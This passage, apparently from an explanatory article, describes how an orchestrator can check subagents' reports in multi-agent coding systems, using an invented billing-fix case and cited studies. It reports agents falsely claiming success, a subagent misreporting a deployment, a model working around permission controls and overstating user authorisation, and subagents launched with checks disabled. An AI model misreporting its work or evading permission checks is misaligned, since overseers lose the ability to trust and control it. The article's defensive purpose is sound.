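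An agent's own view of its progress is a poor substitute for the record. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) asked models to label the stage of a customer-service task in every message. Midway through a task, at most 11.5% of GPT-5.5's labels were correct. GPT-6 Astra's labels at that point were all correct after the researchers removed some extra formatting, but it recognised only 48.1% of finished tasks as finished. An orchestrator that relied on these labels could stop one job too early and keep another running after it was finished.

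Advani's results also support checking independently. In airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of the jobs they failed. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, they claimed success in 3% of failed jobs. The tasks differed in other ways, so the customer's ability to check may not explain the whole difference.

MewDesign's third safeguard is a reviewer that doesn't inherit the worker's assumptions. The reviewer reads the approved plan, the code change and the test results itself, since MewDesign's agents don't send one another summaries. If the billing subagent instead told a reviewer that the only fault was an ignored date, the reviewer might check the date and miss a rounding error. Two copies of one model still tend to make the same mistakes, even when they read the record separately.

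Pang and colleagues have evaluated the design only lightly. They audited 50 records from 26 work items at their own company, created over about three days in July. Five code changes reached the point where the system locks a version for testing. Three of these went on to a test release with evidence from the running service, and the other two stopped. In one case, a new commit appeared after testing, so the system discarded the earlier approval and evidence, and the reviewer refused to reuse results from before the change.

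The system's main designer carried out the audit, which had no comparison group. Nobody introduced faults to see whether the system would stop them. Some of the system's rules are only instructions to the agents, and people still controlled every release to customers. The study therefore shows that a company can work this way, but not that doing so catches more failures than ordinary review.

It also gives an example of the delay, a change that took almost nine hours to get from a written plan to a verified test release, including time spent waiting for people. The first approval of the plan didn't count because the person had added extra words, and a valid one arrived about two hours later.

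### A checking procedure

The billing firm can use the same ideas without building five specialised agents. Its orchestrator should go through each report in five steps:

1. **List the claims.** The orchestrator splits the report into statements that could be true or false separately, including implied ones. "Fixed" implies that the new code is correct for every kind of plan change, and that the repair broke nothing else.
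2. **Name the record that would prove each claim.** It should do this before looking at the subagent's evidence. Otherwise it may settle for whatever the subagent attached.
3. **Inspect the final state.** It opens the files, queries the database and checks the running service itself.
4. **Test what the report doesn't mention.** It lists every file and record that changed, scans the unexpected ones, and tries cases that the subagent's tests left out.
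5. **Decide what happens next.** It accepts the work, returns it, reassigns it or stops the job.

The orchestrator should accept the work if every claim that matters has evidence for the current version. If specific evidence is missing, it should return the work, say what is missing and keep the parts that are already proven. If the work comes back twice with the same gap, it should reassign the task. The new subagent should get the original request and the proven facts, but not the old subagent's theory of what went wrong. The orchestrator should stop and call a person if it can't establish what state the system is in, or if continuing could do harm.

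Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to concentrate on claims that determine what gets accepted, merged, deployed or built upon. The firm doesn't need to prove every sentence in the report. A wrong version number on a deployment matters, for example, but a wrong count of edited files may not.

### "Fixed and deployed"

In the invented billing case, the orchestrator finds that the test log contains 48 passing tests for commit 7c1. A programmer saw that log and approved "the proration branch", without naming a commit. The subagent then changed how the code rounds to the nearest cent, which created commit 9e4, and asked the deployment service to release the latest version of the branch. The service accepted the request. The live billing system is healthy, but it is still running last week's code.

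| Claim | Test log | Code change | Live service |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | True for 7c1; no evidence for 9e4 | Shows whether the subagent altered or deleted any tests | No evidence |
| The code now charges by the day | True for the cases tested on 7c1 | Shows the new calculation, but not that it always works | No evidence until the new code is running |
| The repair is deployed | No evidence | No evidence | False: the old version is running |
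| Customers now get correct invoices | No evidence | No evidence | False: the disputed invoice still comes to $500 |
| Nothing else changed (implied) | No evidence | Lists the changed files, but not changes to customer records | The database's own log shows any changed records |

The subagent had some basis for each part of its report, since it had seen the tests pass and the deployment service accept the request. It probably mistook the acceptance for the release.

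The orchestrator cancels the queued request before dealing with the false claim, because the request would soon put 9e4 into service, including a rounding change that nobody has tested or approved. It then returns the job and asks the subagent to run the tests on 9e4. The programmer reviews the new results and approves that exact commit. The firm also changes the deployment service so that it accepts only a commit with its own approval, because a branch name can refer to different code an hour later.

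Once the service reports a release, the orchestrator confirms that 9e4 is running. It has the live system calculate the disputed invoice without sending it, and gets $250. It also tries a plan change on the 16th of a 31-day month, which should come to $251.61, and scans the other files the subagent changed.

The orchestrator can now write a better report than the one it received: "Commit 9e4 is live and calculates both test invoices correctly. We have not yet refunded the 213 customers." Yang and colleagues recommend this form, which includes the version, the conditions of the check and any remaining work. They have not tested whether it leads people to make better decisions.

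### When to withdraw a subagent's authority

Returning faulty work is routine. Withdrawing authority during a job is for cases in which the subagent's access has itself become a risk. The billing firm's orchestrator should do so if the subagent:

- tries to act outside its mandate or get around a block;
- changes the tests or logs that others use to judge its work;
- reports an action that the log shows it never took;
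- starts to follow instructions that it found in a customer's complaint or another tool result;
- keeps using money or permissions after two returns without closing the gap.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives examples of the first kind. Anthropic found the model less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But its internal monitoring caught rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started subagents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. The model was trying to finish the user's task, but a subagent that behaved this way would still be unsafe to leave connected to the payment system.

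The orchestrator doesn't need proof of misconduct to withdraw a subagent's authority. At invented prices for the firm, redoing a repair costs $20, and an uncaught failure in the live database costs $20,000. Withdrawing authority is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the subagent will cause such a failure. If the subagent is in a sandbox and can only write drafts, an uncaught failure costs $200, so the chance has to be above 10%.

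The harness should first revoke the subagent's credentials, because a message telling it to stop works only if it obeys. The orchestrator should then cancel any queued actions, such as a refund or a deployment, since these can still run after the subagent has stopped. Finally, the orchestrator should save the logs and files, list what the subagent changed, and restore the last version that passed its checks if any of those changes are in doubt.

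The harness should withdraw authority automatically when it detects a clear breach, such as an edited log, because an orchestrator that runs on the same model as the subagent might find the subagent's excuse convincing. The orchestrator can handle cases that need judgement, such as deciding whether a subagent is still making progress. The orchestrator should be able to remove permissions without asking, but only the operator should restore them.

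The orchestrator shouldn't wait for the subagent to correct itself. Only 9.33% of the episodes Tang and colleagues studied showed how the problem ended. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it fixed the problem unprompted.

A replacement subagent may run into the same trouble. When one session in a project contained a problem of the kind Tang and colleagues studied, the next session did too 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. This may be because some projects are harder or have worse instructions. The orchestrator should therefore reread its own request before it reassigns the billing repair. If a second subagent fails at the same point, the orchestrator should stop and ask a programmer, because a third attempt would probably fail there too.
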